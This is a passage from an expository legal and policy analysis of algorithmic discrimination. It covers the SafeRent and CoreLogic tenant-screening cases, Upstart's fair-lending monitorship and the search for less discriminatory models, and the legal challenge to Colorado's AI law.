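The judge dismissed only the claims under the state's consumer protection law. Those claims required conduct that was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and the complaint did not allege facts showing such conduct. She allowed all the claims against Metropolitan to proceed.

### Causation after Inclusive Communities

The harder question was whether the tenants had connected the score to a racial disparity. The leading case on this is the US Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A nonprofit had accused Texas of approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The state had approved credits for 49.7 percent of proposed non-elderly units in areas less than 10 percent white, compared with 37.4 percent in areas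 at least 90 percent white.

The Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. It also wrote limits on them, and suggested that the Texas claim might fail:

- The plaintiff must identify a policy that causes the disparity, and a single decision about where to build may not be a policy at all.
- The plaintiff must allege facts or produce statistics that show the causal connection, and courts should examine this early.
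- Defendants may keep a policy if they can prove that it is necessary to achieve a valid interest.
- The act is aimed at "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, feared that if a statistical gap alone were enough to establish liability, landlords and agencies would adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued. He called the safeguard against this a "robust causality requirement". A Department of Housing and Urban Development regulation already set out a three-step test much like the one in employment law, though the department has since changed its position on that rule.

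The SafeRent complaint easily met the first requirement, since a formula that scores applicants in bulk is a policy. The evidence of causation was thinner because the tenants had no figures on SafeRent scores by race or on how often landlords rejected each group. They relied on national credit statistics and reasoned that, because low credit scores lead to rejections and Black and Hispanic people and voucher holders have lower credit scores on average, the policy would exclude more of them.

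Kelley accepted the inference for the time being. SafeRent objected that credit history was only one input to the score, but she noted that all the others except eviction history were also financial, and that even evictions may result from unpaid rent. SafeRent kept the weights secret, so the tenants could hardly state them.

Her reasoning supports the direction of the effect better than its size. A landlord with a very low cutoff would reject few people of any race. The national figures may also exaggerate the credit gap within the proposed race class, which included only voucher holders, who must have low incomes to qualify. To the extent that the national gap reflects differences in income, the gap among voucher holders should be smaller. SafeRent's records, matched with data on race and vouchers, would have been much better evidence.

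The Supreme Court had also said, in the defendants' favor, that the causation requirement protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". SafeRent did not create the gap in wealth or credit, but Kelley replied that it had chosen to build a product that relied on the gap. This seems the better reading, because the disparity a defendant must have caused is the one in who gets housing. Duke Power, the defendant in *Griggs*, had not created North Carolina's unequal schools either, and the Supreme Court relied on *Griggs* throughout its 2015 opinion.

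Other courts may be less receptive. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit cited several appeals courts that have treated "robust causality" as a significant hurdle. One is the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas and in 2019 upheld the dismissal of a suit over landlords' refusal to accept vouchers. Kelley also disagreed with courts that require plaintiffs to allege from the start that a policy is artificial, arbitrary and unnecessary, and a complaint like Louis's might well have failed in those courts.

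SafeRent would have had a chance to justify the score later in the case. The tenants acknowledged in their complaint that applicants with higher scores generally turn out to be better tenants. But a score can predict well across all applicants and poorly for voucher holders, so the company would have needed evidence about voucher holders in particular. The tenants could then have proposed a less discriminatory alternative, such as a model that takes the voucher into account.

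### The settlement

None of this evidence reached a trial. The two sides entered mediation in November 2023 and filed a settlement the following March. *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes for Settlement Purposes*, by the tenants' lawyers Webber, Corman and colleagues (2024), summarises its terms. SafeRent agreed to pay $1.175 million into a fund for the applicants and administrative costs, plus up to $1.1 million in legal fees, for a maximum of $2.275 million.

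The restrictions on scoring last five years and depend on which of three scoring models a landlord buys. For the Affordable Model, SafeRent must leave the score and any recommendation based on a screening score out of every report. For the Market Model and the No-Credit Model, it may include them only if the landlord certifies that the applicant does not currently receive a voucher. Neither restriction applies if the National Fair Housing Alliance (a civil rights group) or another organisation acceptable to both sides validates a score for use on voucher holders. SafeRent must also train landlords on the differences between the models. The motion does not limit these changes to Massachusetts, although only people denied housing there could claim money.

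Requiring outside validation addresses the main complaint about accuracy, and a developer cannot meet this requirement by testing its own product in private. But the motion does not specify a statistical standard for the validator to apply. A score might predict voucher holders' missed payments quite well and still lead to Black applicants being rejected far more often, and "validated" could mean that the score passed a test for predictive accuracy, for racial disparity, or for both.

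The restrictions also leave landlords a substitute, because the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) excludes ordinary credit scores, such as FICO scores, from its definition of "tenant screening score". A landlord who no longer receives a SafeRent Score for a voucher holder could reject her for poor credit instead, which would reproduce much of the alleged problem. The landlord would at least have to make that decision without a recommendation from SafeRent.

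The payment terms suggest how hard the case would have been to prove. SafeRent was to supply contact details for applicants its system had recommended declining or accepting with conditions. To be paid, applicants then had to document a voucher or swear that they had held one, and members of the race class had to swear that they were Black or Hispanic.

Kelley approved the settlement in November 2024. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) permanently dismissed the claims against SafeRent and kept the court's power to enforce the agreement for five years after the company confirms it has made the changes. SafeRent denied wrongdoing, and the order bars anyone from using the settlement as evidence of liability. No court decided whether the score had a disparate impact, whether it predicted voucher holders' behaviour or whether a better model was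 available, and no appeals court reviewed Kelley's view that the Fair Housing Act applied to SafeRent.

### Why CoreLogic won

The same company had already won a trial under its former name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. That case concerned CrimSAFE, a product that searches for applicants' criminal records. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her in Connecticut after an accident in 2015 left him with a brain injury. The property manager, WinnResidential, rejected him in April 2016 because CrimSAFE had found a record, a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania that was later withdrawn. Mikhail moved in more than a year after the rejection.

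Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in 2018, alleging that screening by criminal record had a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. The court refused to dismiss the case in 2019, and Kelley later relied on that ruling. But after a ten-day trial, Bryant found for CoreLogic on the housing claims in *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (2023), issued six days before Kelley's decision.

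The Second Circuit affirmed that result in February 2026 on somewhat different grounds. It agreed with Kelley that the Fair Housing Act excludes no class of defendant. But a plaintiff must prove proximate cause, meaning that the defendant's conduct led directly to the harm. Foreseeable harm is not enough. The court found that WinnResidential's own choices came between CrimSAFE and the rejection.

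The decisive fact was that the landlord had set the criteria. CrimSAFE let each landlord choose which types of offence to search for, whether to include charges as well as convictions, and how far back to go, up to 99 years for a conviction. WinnResidential had also chosen to hide the details from its on-site staff. The report included instructions for them to verify that the record applied to the applicant and to follow their own policies, but the leasing agent told Arroyo only that her son's application had been denied.

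| | SafeRent Score, as alleged | CrimSAFE, as found at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the criteria | SafeRent | The landlord |
| What the landlord chose | A minimum score and a conditional range | Offence types, severity and lookback period |
| What the landlord could see | The score, without its weights or data sources | The full record, by default |
| Who made the decision | SafeRent "effectively" controlled it | The landlord |

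This distinction favours Louis, but SafeRent could have contested it. Landlords chose the cutoff, and Douglas's successful appeal shows that at least one was willing to overrule the result. An appeals court that applied the Second Circuit's test strictly might have held that the landlord's decision broke the causal chain in Louis too. The tenants' best answer would have been Metropolitan's statement that it could not override the screening. Kelley was ruling on allegations, whereas the Connecticut judges had a trial record, and the Second Circuit's decision does not bind courts in Massachusetts.

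The appeal also made it harder for organisations to sue. The Second Circuit held that the housing center lacked standing to sue because it had no injury of its own, and an advocacy group cannot create one by spending money to oppose a practice. The court relied on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. Only the center had brought the claim about Black applicants, since the Arroyos are Hispanic. Before the Supreme Court's decision, Kelley had allowed a community agency in Somerville to sue SafeRent. That agency might still have standing because it helps voucher holders find apartments, but other groups will have to show that a screening product disrupts services they already provide.

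Developers could conclude from the two cases that they should give customers more settings, show them the underlying records and tell them that the decision is theirs. Workday already emphasises its customers' control over its hiring software. These practices may improve decisions if landlords use the information, but they also move the legal risk to landlords who may not look at the records. When Arroyo complained to Connecticut's human rights commission, WinnResidential answered that it did not know the facts behind the criminal background findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports.

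## Lending models and the search for less discriminatory alternatives

The tenants who sued SafeRent settled before they could propose a less discriminatory scoring model. Lending offers more evidence on whether such models exist, because some lenders have spent years testing their credit models for discrimination. One of them, Upstart, let an outside monitor look for alternatives to its model and publish the findings.

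### Why equally accurate models treat groups differently

A model's accuracy depends on how many mistakes it makes, regardless of who bears them. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for loans, and 30 people in each group would repay. A lender using one model approves ten men who will default and rejects ten women who would have repaid. It approves 40 men and 20 women, so the impact ratio, which is the women's approval rate divided by the men's, is 0.50. With a second model, it makes five mistakes of each kind in each group and approves 30 men and 30 women. Both models are right about 80 of the 100 applicants, and both leave the lender with ten bad loans and ten lost customers.

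Training a lending model involves many arbitrary choices, such as which inputs to include, how to fill in missing values and which random sample of records to use. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate but approve different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) concludes that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with a smaller disparate impact almost always exists. The paper acknowledges that the improvement may be modest, especially if the original model makes few errors.

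Multiplicity makes the third step of the disparate impact test more useful to plaintiffs, because a rejected borrower can propose another version of the lender's own model that predicts the same outcome from the same data.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) works out when accuracy and equal approval rates conflict, as a lender might claim they always do. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, of whom 60 and 50 would repay. A perfect model produces a gap of ten percentage points in approval rates, and closing the gap requires mistakes, such as rejecting ten good borrowers from the first group. The lender would still approve 100 of the 110 good borrowers and nobody else. Real credit models are much less accurate than that, so in principle each leaves room for an equally accurate model with no gap. However, the calculation allows any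 pattern of approvals. An actual model has to work from applicants' records, which may not contain enough information to produce the required pattern.

### The search procedure

A typical search has six steps:

1. Estimate past applicants' race if the lender has not recorded it.
2. Divide the records into three sets, for training, comparison and a final check.
3. Train many candidate models on the first set, varying the inputs, the settings or the random sample.
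4. Measure each candidate's accuracy and impact ratio on the second set.
5. Discard any candidate that another one beats on both measures. The remaining models form the frontier, along which a better impact ratio always costs some accuracy.
6. Choose a model from the frontier and check it on the third set, which played no part in training or choosing it.

The lender uses race only to compare candidate models, not as an input to the finished model. The dispute over Colorado's AI law is partly about whether even this use amounts to race discrimination.

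Lenders carry out these steps unevenly. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study, found that a few firms train thousands of candidates and pick the fairest one that performs within 1 to 2 percent of the best, while others search far less. One participant complained of "no concrete, crispy, guidance" from regulators.

### Estimating race

American mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but lenders generally may not ask about it for personal loans, car loans or credit cards, so they estimate it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal consumer lending regulator, published its own method in 2014 and has used it to supervise lenders, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates race from a person's surname and address.

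Suppose, with only two groups and invented figures, that 30 percent of the people with a certain surname are Black and 70 percent are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to four in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is

(0.30 × 4) ÷ (0.30 × 4 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.63

The formula assumes that, within each race, surname is unrelated to where people live. A lender can count this applicant as 0.63 of a Black applicant or assign all applicants to their most likely group. Both methods will produce some classification errors.

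Random errors in classifying applicants by race make the disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants have approval rates of 60 and 42 percent, a true impact ratio of 0.70. If the lender puts a random fifth of each group in the wrong racial category, the measured rates become 56.4 and 45.6 percent. The ratio rises to 0.81, so a model that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

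Errors that correlate with where people live can exaggerate the disparity instead. Suppose the lender correctly identifies 800 Black applicants, who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and approves 38 percent of them. It counts the other 200, who live in mixed areas, as white and approves 58 percent of them. If it classifies all the white applicants correctly, the measured ratio of Black to white approval rates is 0.64.

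These errors can also distort a comparison between two models. An alternative model that drops an input related to location might mainly help applicants whom the method can identify as Black, and the measured improvement would then overstate the benefit to Black applicants as a whole. A lender can check for this if it has a sample of applicants who have stated their race.

### Which alternative could the law require?

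In an invented example, a lender uses model A, and its search has found models B and C. The lender measures accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio |
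|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.740 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.738 | 58% | 47% | 0.81 |
| Model C | 0.700 | 55% | 52% | 0.95 |

Out of every 1,000 pairs of borrowers, model B ranks two fewer correctly than model A, and model C ranks 40 fewer. B just passes the four-fifths threshold, and C nearly eliminates the gap.

Official descriptions of the legal standard differ on how well an alternative must meet the lender's needs. The commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, long described a practice as potentially illegal if the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact. The federal withdrawal from disparate impact extended to Regulation B in 2026. Bank examiners' procedures referred to an alternative that is "approximately equally effective", and some courts have left out "approximately". Black and colleagues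 point to the Bureau's actions against the car finance arms of Honda and Toyota, in which it listed alternatives that would have cost the lenders some interest revenue. If regulators considered those alternatives viable, they accepted that an alternative could reduce a lender's revenue.

*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on consumer protection law and algorithms, lists three thresholds that recur in lenders' practice. An alternative may qualify if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, is within the statistical uncertainty around the current model's, or is better than that of an earlier model the lender used. Suppose the lender's previous model had an AUC of 0.690. If the lender measured AUC on 1,000 borrowers who defaulted and 9,000 who repaid, the standard error of A's AUC is about 0.009.

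| Test for an acceptable alternative | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy at least equal to A's | Fails | Fails |
| Within two percentage points of A | Passes | Fails |
| Within one standard error of A | Passes | Fails |
| More accurate than the previous model | Passes | Passes |

A plaintiff would have a strong case for B unless the court required equal accuracy to the third decimal place. A plaintiff would find it very hard to make the lender adopt C. The best argument for C is that the lender recently used a less accurate model, but a company that has improved its product can reasonably object to giving up the improvement.

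If the two groups are equal in size, the lender approves 51 percent of all applicants with model A, 52.5 percent with B and 53.5 percent with C. AUC measures only how well a model ranks applicants, so it does not show how many of the extra loans would default. To compare the models' costs fairly, the lender should hold the overall approval rate constant or estimate the profit from each model.

### The Upstart reviews

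Upstart runs an online platform that underwrites and prices consumer loans for banks and investors. Its machine learning model uses unconventional data, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded in a report that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax and two statistical consultancies review its model.

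Before testing began, Upstart changed the model to group colleges by graduates' average income instead of incoming students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the income figures so that minority-serving institutions, as a group, scored the same as other colleges.

The monitor first checked whether any input was a close proxy for a protected characteristic, meaning that its predictive value came solely or largely from its correlation with that characteristic. It found no evidence of close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. But it could test inputs only one at a time, and a machine learning model may combine several harmless-looking inputs into something that closely tracks race.

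The monitor then compared outcomes, treating a disparity in approvals as large enough to matter if a group's approval rate was below 90% of the comparison group's, a stricter threshold than four-fifths. According to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021), the first results showed no significant disparities in price but a statistically significant disparity in approvals between Black and non-Hispanic white applicants. In early 2022, Black applicants' approval rate was still below 90% of the rate for non-Hispanic white applicants. The monitor did not test for disparities affecting Native American or multiracial applicants because it could not estimate reliably enough who belonged to those groups.

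Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) describes the search for alternatives. The team tried many combinations of Upstart's inputs and adjusted the settings that control training. It measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, which covers both default and early repayment and is lower for better models. Two alternatives stood out, and both significantly improved the approval ratio for Black applicants:

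| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Model 4 would have raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but the monitor favoured model 2 because model 2's error score was within 10 points of the original model's. The standard error of the original model's average score was 10 points, so new validation data would move that average by up to 10 points about 68 percent of the time. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this much uncertainty when it deployed the original model, so the company could hardly call an alternative within the same range unfit for its business.

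The profit estimates probably exaggerate the cost. They are calculated as if the original model's predictions were correct, so any loan it rated too risky counts as a bad loan. The monitor found that the original model predicted too many defaults. The estimates also show that Upstart, which earns a fee on each accepted loan, would have gained from either alternative, while its banks and investors would have borne any losses.

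Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended using the method on future models instead of adopting model 2. By the final report, in March 2024, Upstart had adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations. It tests for disparate impact before each model update and searches for alternatives if a ratio falls below 0.90. But Upstart refused to accept the loss of accuracy that the monitor considered tolerable, and the two sides reached an impasse.

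Upstart tests two models on the same sets of borrowers and measures the difference on each set. This is the better way to tell whether one model is more accurate, because an unusually hard set of borrowers raises both models' errors and the effect largely cancels out. One model can be reliably five points worse than the other even if both scores vary by ten points from one set to another. The monitor replied that a reliable difference may still be too small to matter in practice. Upstart's own practice gives this some support, since the company typically wants an improvement of at least one point before updating a model.

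The monitor's threshold also has a weakness, because it depends on how much validation the lender does. With the 15 rounds of validation that Upstart uses for its own comparisons, the tolerance would shrink from ten points to about five, and model 2 would only just qualify. A lender that tested its models less thoroughly would have to accept larger losses of accuracy. The legal question concerns the needs of the business, so a limit based on expected financial losses would fit it more closely.

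The monitor also tested how much a small difference in accuracy matters for later loans. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the team had used data running into 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, so the alternative had indirectly benefited from the later loans.

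Upstart argued that it depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. It also offered its own method, which it said could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate it. The final report warned that lenders might rarely or never adopt an alternative under a rule requiring exactly equal performance.

### Gains that disappear on new data

The monitor found that less discriminatory alternatives commonly lose some accuracy, because developers have already tuned the original model to do as well as possible on the chosen metric. This differs from the academic claim that equally accurate alternatives are nearly always available. Both can be true if small reductions in disparity often require no loss of accuracy and large ones usually do.

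Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search for less discriminatory models. They retrained the same type of model up to 100 times on random samples of the data, picked the version with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups, and measured it on fresh data. On a dataset for predicting whether people earn over $50,000 a year, the gap shrank by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and by about one point for random forests, which combine many trees. The random forests also became slightly more accurate, while logistic regression, a simpler method, lost accuracy. On a smaller dataset of German borrowers, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no statistically significant reduction.

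When a lender picks the model with the smallest measured gap, random error tends to make that model look better than it is. Suppose 100 candidate models all have a true gap of 18 points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The smallest measured gap will average about 15.5 points, although no model is better than the others. Testing the chosen model on fresh data would reveal the error. A lender that reports only the data used to compare the models could advertise an improvement that does not exist, a practice that Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall have called "D-hacking".

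Laufer and colleagues point out that plaintiffs can benefit from luck too. By the time of a lawsuit, the plaintiff's expert may have all the available data, including the decisions on actual applicants, and can keep adjusting a model until it beats the lender's on both measures. No fresh data remain to test it. The researchers would therefore ask whether the alternative could reasonably have been expected to do better, and would be suspicious of one much more complex than the original. They would judge the lender's past conduct using only the data it had before deployment, though a court choosing a model for future use would do better to use all the available data.

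Their experiment also suggests that a lender's records of rejected models are weak evidence of bad faith. With random forests, the model that looked best in the comparison was the best on fresh data in only 30 to 37 percent of trials, so even a careful lender will often have rejected a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory.

### When to stop searching

Sceptics object that a search could go on forever. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable, but they also show that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently get very close. They note that Gillis and two colleagues have developed a method that uses mathematical optimisation to find less discriminatory alternatives for simple linear models.

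Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule for lenders that repeatedly retrain a model. The expected gain from one more attempt is the chance that it beats the best model so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. After *t* attempts, that chance is at most

1 − ((*t* − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1))

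where α is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. The bound stays valid even if the lender looks at the results after every attempt.

Suppose the lender in the invented example has trained 61 models, and the best, B, has a gap of 11 percentage points. If α is 0.05, the chance that the next model beats B is at most about 11 percent. No improvement can exceed 11 points, so the expected gain is at most 0.11 × 11, or about 1.2 points. After 1,001 models, the limit falls to about 0.1 points. The limit is conservative because it covers the case in which any better model would close the gap completely. In experiments on public datasets, Hays and colleagues found that the actual gain from training another model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 attempts.

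The rule requires the lender to say how much it would spend to reduce the gap by one point, but the law gives no figure. It also covers only the training procedure the lender repeats, so a thousand retrainings with the same flawed inputs cannot show that better inputs are unavailable. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes searching across model types as well as among versions of one type, using mortgage lending as its example.

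### Who has to search

Black and colleagues would make the lender responsible for searching for less discriminatory alternatives because it holds the data and the development system. In their view, a lender that has not made a reasonable search cannot claim at the second step that its model is necessary. The lender would have to measure disparities before and after deployment, compare alternatives, and document why it stopped searching. Plaintiffs could still propose an alternative the lender overlooked at the third step.

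There is some precedent for this. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, decided soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court required an employer to show that it had no acceptable alternative with less racial impact. In 1975, however, the Supreme Court described showing an alternative as the complaining party's task, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 largely followed that approach for employment. Black and colleagues answer that neither the 1975 decision nor the Act expressly ruled out considering alternatives at the second step. That reading is possible, but a court adopting it would have to go beyond the usual division of the burden. The practical argument is stronger. Even with Upstart's cooperation, the monitor needed most of two years to identify alternatives, and by then the model had changed.

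State regulators can demand testing before courts settle the question. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) made public an agreement with Earnest Operations, a private student loan company. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, all of which Earnest denies.

Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, which affected their approval rates and loan terms. Earnest had allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact. It then designed a second model at least partly to replicate decisions made under the first, which would have carried over any bias in them. The state also objected to a rule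 that, until June 2023, automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card. It further alleged that staff gave some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons because the correct ones were missing from a drop-down menu.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the college default rate and a college ranking in its models. It must test its underwriting models for fair lending problems every year and after events such as a model update. It must also keep each model's test results, training data and settings, which would give an investigator much of the information a plaintiff usually lacks. Earnest must modify its models as needed to comply with fair lending law, but the agreement does not expressly require a search for less discriminatory alternatives or specify how much accuracy Earnest would have to give up.

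## Colorado's AI law and the claim that preventing disparate impact is discrimination

Massachusetts required one lender to test its models as part of a settlement. Colorado tried to impose similar duties by statute on most companies that use software to make important decisions about people. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024 while expressing "reservations", according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*. Lawmakers later postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the suit. Colorado replaced the statute in May, before it took effect.

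The Justice Department argued that a duty to prevent unequal effects pushes companies into race discrimination. Little in that argument is specific to Colorado. If it is right, Upstart's searches for less discriminatory lending models are legally suspect too.

### What the 2024 law required

SB 24-205 covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care, and legal or government services. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic.

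Most deployers also had to run a risk management programme, and to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the measures of its performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce it. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law. Companies that followed these procedures gained a rebuttable presumption that they had used reasonable care.

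The definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded a company's testing of its own system for discrimination. It also excluded the use of a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The second exemption became a main target of the lawsuit.

### The lawsuit and the executive order

xAI filed its complaint on April 9, 2026. Its free-speech claim was that the law would force it to change what its models say, and would burden users' right to receive information, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. That claim is more plausible for a chatbot's answers on a political question than for a score that a landlord uses to reject a tenant. The company also argued that the law was vague, that it regulated business outside Colorado and that it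 violated equal protection.

The Justice Department intervened on April 24, on the equal protection claim alone. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the United States can join any equal protection case that the Attorney General certifies as of general public importance. The intervention was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025, according to the National Law Review.

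That order, Executive Order 14365, set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's statute as one that might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. It also called for a legislative proposal to override conflicting state laws, and a National AI Legislative Framework followed in March 2026, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) notes. The president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, so the administration needs either a court or Congress to do it.

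### The argument that the duty compels discrimination

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case page *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the core of the government's complaint. The government argues that deployers must monitor results by group, that some disparity will inevitably appear, and that nobody can be sure in advance whether a court would find it unlawful. The safest course is therefore to adjust the system until the disparity disappears, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". On this view, Colorado has caused companies to make decisions by race. A state may do that only if it satisfies strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means.

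The argument comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters written and oral exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the captain exam, 16 of 25 white candidates and three of eight Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.59. None of the Black candidates on either exam ranked high enough for immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued.

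The Supreme Court ruled for those firefighters by five votes to four. It held that discarding the results because of their racial pattern was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. A gap in pass rates was not enough, because the exams might have been job-related. The majority decided the case under Title VII and did not rule on the constitutional question. But Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales", and that the Court would eventually have to decide whether equal protection allows it. The Justice Department in effect asked the Colorado court to decide that question.

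The best precedent for the claim that preventing disparate impact is discrimination may be *Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998). When the Federal Communications Commission reviewed radio stations' licences, it compared the racial make-up of their staff with that of the local workforce. A federal appeals court held that this pressured stations to hire by race, even though the rules never ordered them to.

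Colorado's law presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it followed certain procedures, even if its results were unequal. The law also covered only "unlawful" differences. If that word applies to "impact" as well as to "treatment", as seems the natural reading, a company could keep a disparity that it could justify. These provisions answer the charge that Colorado demanded equal outcomes. They are a weaker answer to the charge that it pressured companies to remove disparities, since a company unsure whether its justification would hold up might still do so.

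The law never operated long enough to produce evidence of how many companies would have done so. Upstart's refusal to adopt a less accurate model, even when a civil rights monitor urged it to, suggests that the pressure has limits. But Upstart was cooperating voluntarily and did not face a state penalty.

### The argument about the exemption

The government's second argument was that Colorado banned discrimination in general but permitted it when the aim was diversity. The argument draws on *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA, 2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that considered individual applicants' race. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." The Court reasoned that because places are limited, favoring some applicants by race disadvantages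 others, and that the universities' diversity goals were too vague for a court to measure.

Colorado could answer that expanding a pool means recruiting more widely, for instance by advertising at more colleges, and that choosing people from the pool is a separate step. But the statute applied only to systems that played a substantial part in decisions, and few systems that place advertisements do that. The exemption would therefore rarely have applied unless it also covered some selection. A bank might have relied on it for a model that approved extra borrowers from under-represented groups.

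Such a bank would still have faced liability under federal law, which a state cannot waive. But a state has an obvious equal protection problem if it protects some people from discrimination by software and denies others that protection when excluding them increases diversity. This was the stronger of the two arguments, though a court that accepted it could have struck down only the exemption and kept the duty of care.

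### Measuring, choosing and deciding by race

Defenders of disparate impact law distinguish measuring an effect from deciding about a person by race. Counting how many Black and white applicants pass a screen does not change anyone's score. In *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court said that authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools and that awareness of race does not by itself make the effort unlawful.

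Pauline Kim, a law professor, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many ways of reducing a model's disparities are not disparate treatment, because a model has no single neutral version and so no applicant is entitled to a particular one. Kim reads *Ricci* as a case about people who had prepared for a particular exam and then lost the results because of race. The majority wrote that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity, which supports Kim's reading.

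In their September 2026 guidance, the fourteen state attorneys general, who do not include Colorado's, defend disparate impact law as a way to remove unjustified barriers and expose well-disguised intentional discrimination. They recommend data collection as one way to ensure fairness. They also say that civil rights laws "do not pit some people against others", but this understates the conflict. If a company interviews 100 people and changes the model it uses to select them, some applicants who would have been interviewed no longer will be. The better defence is that those applicants had no right to benefit from a bad test.

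How far these arguments apply depends on what a company does about a disparity. In the earlier warehouse example, the software passed 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants.

**Dropping a proxy.** Suppose the developer removes postcode from the model, which then predicts just as well and passes 59 white and 48 Black applicants. Of the four interventions, this is the least open to legal challenge. The model applies the same rule to every applicant without using race, and the company can justify the change on non-racial grounds because postcode didn't improve predictions. The case is harder if postcode did improve predictions and the company dropped it only for its racial effect. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court defined discriminatory purpose as choosing a course at least partly "because of" its adverse effects on a group. A white applicant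 could argue that the company wanted fewer white people to pass, and the company would answer that it wanted to stop penalising people for where they live.

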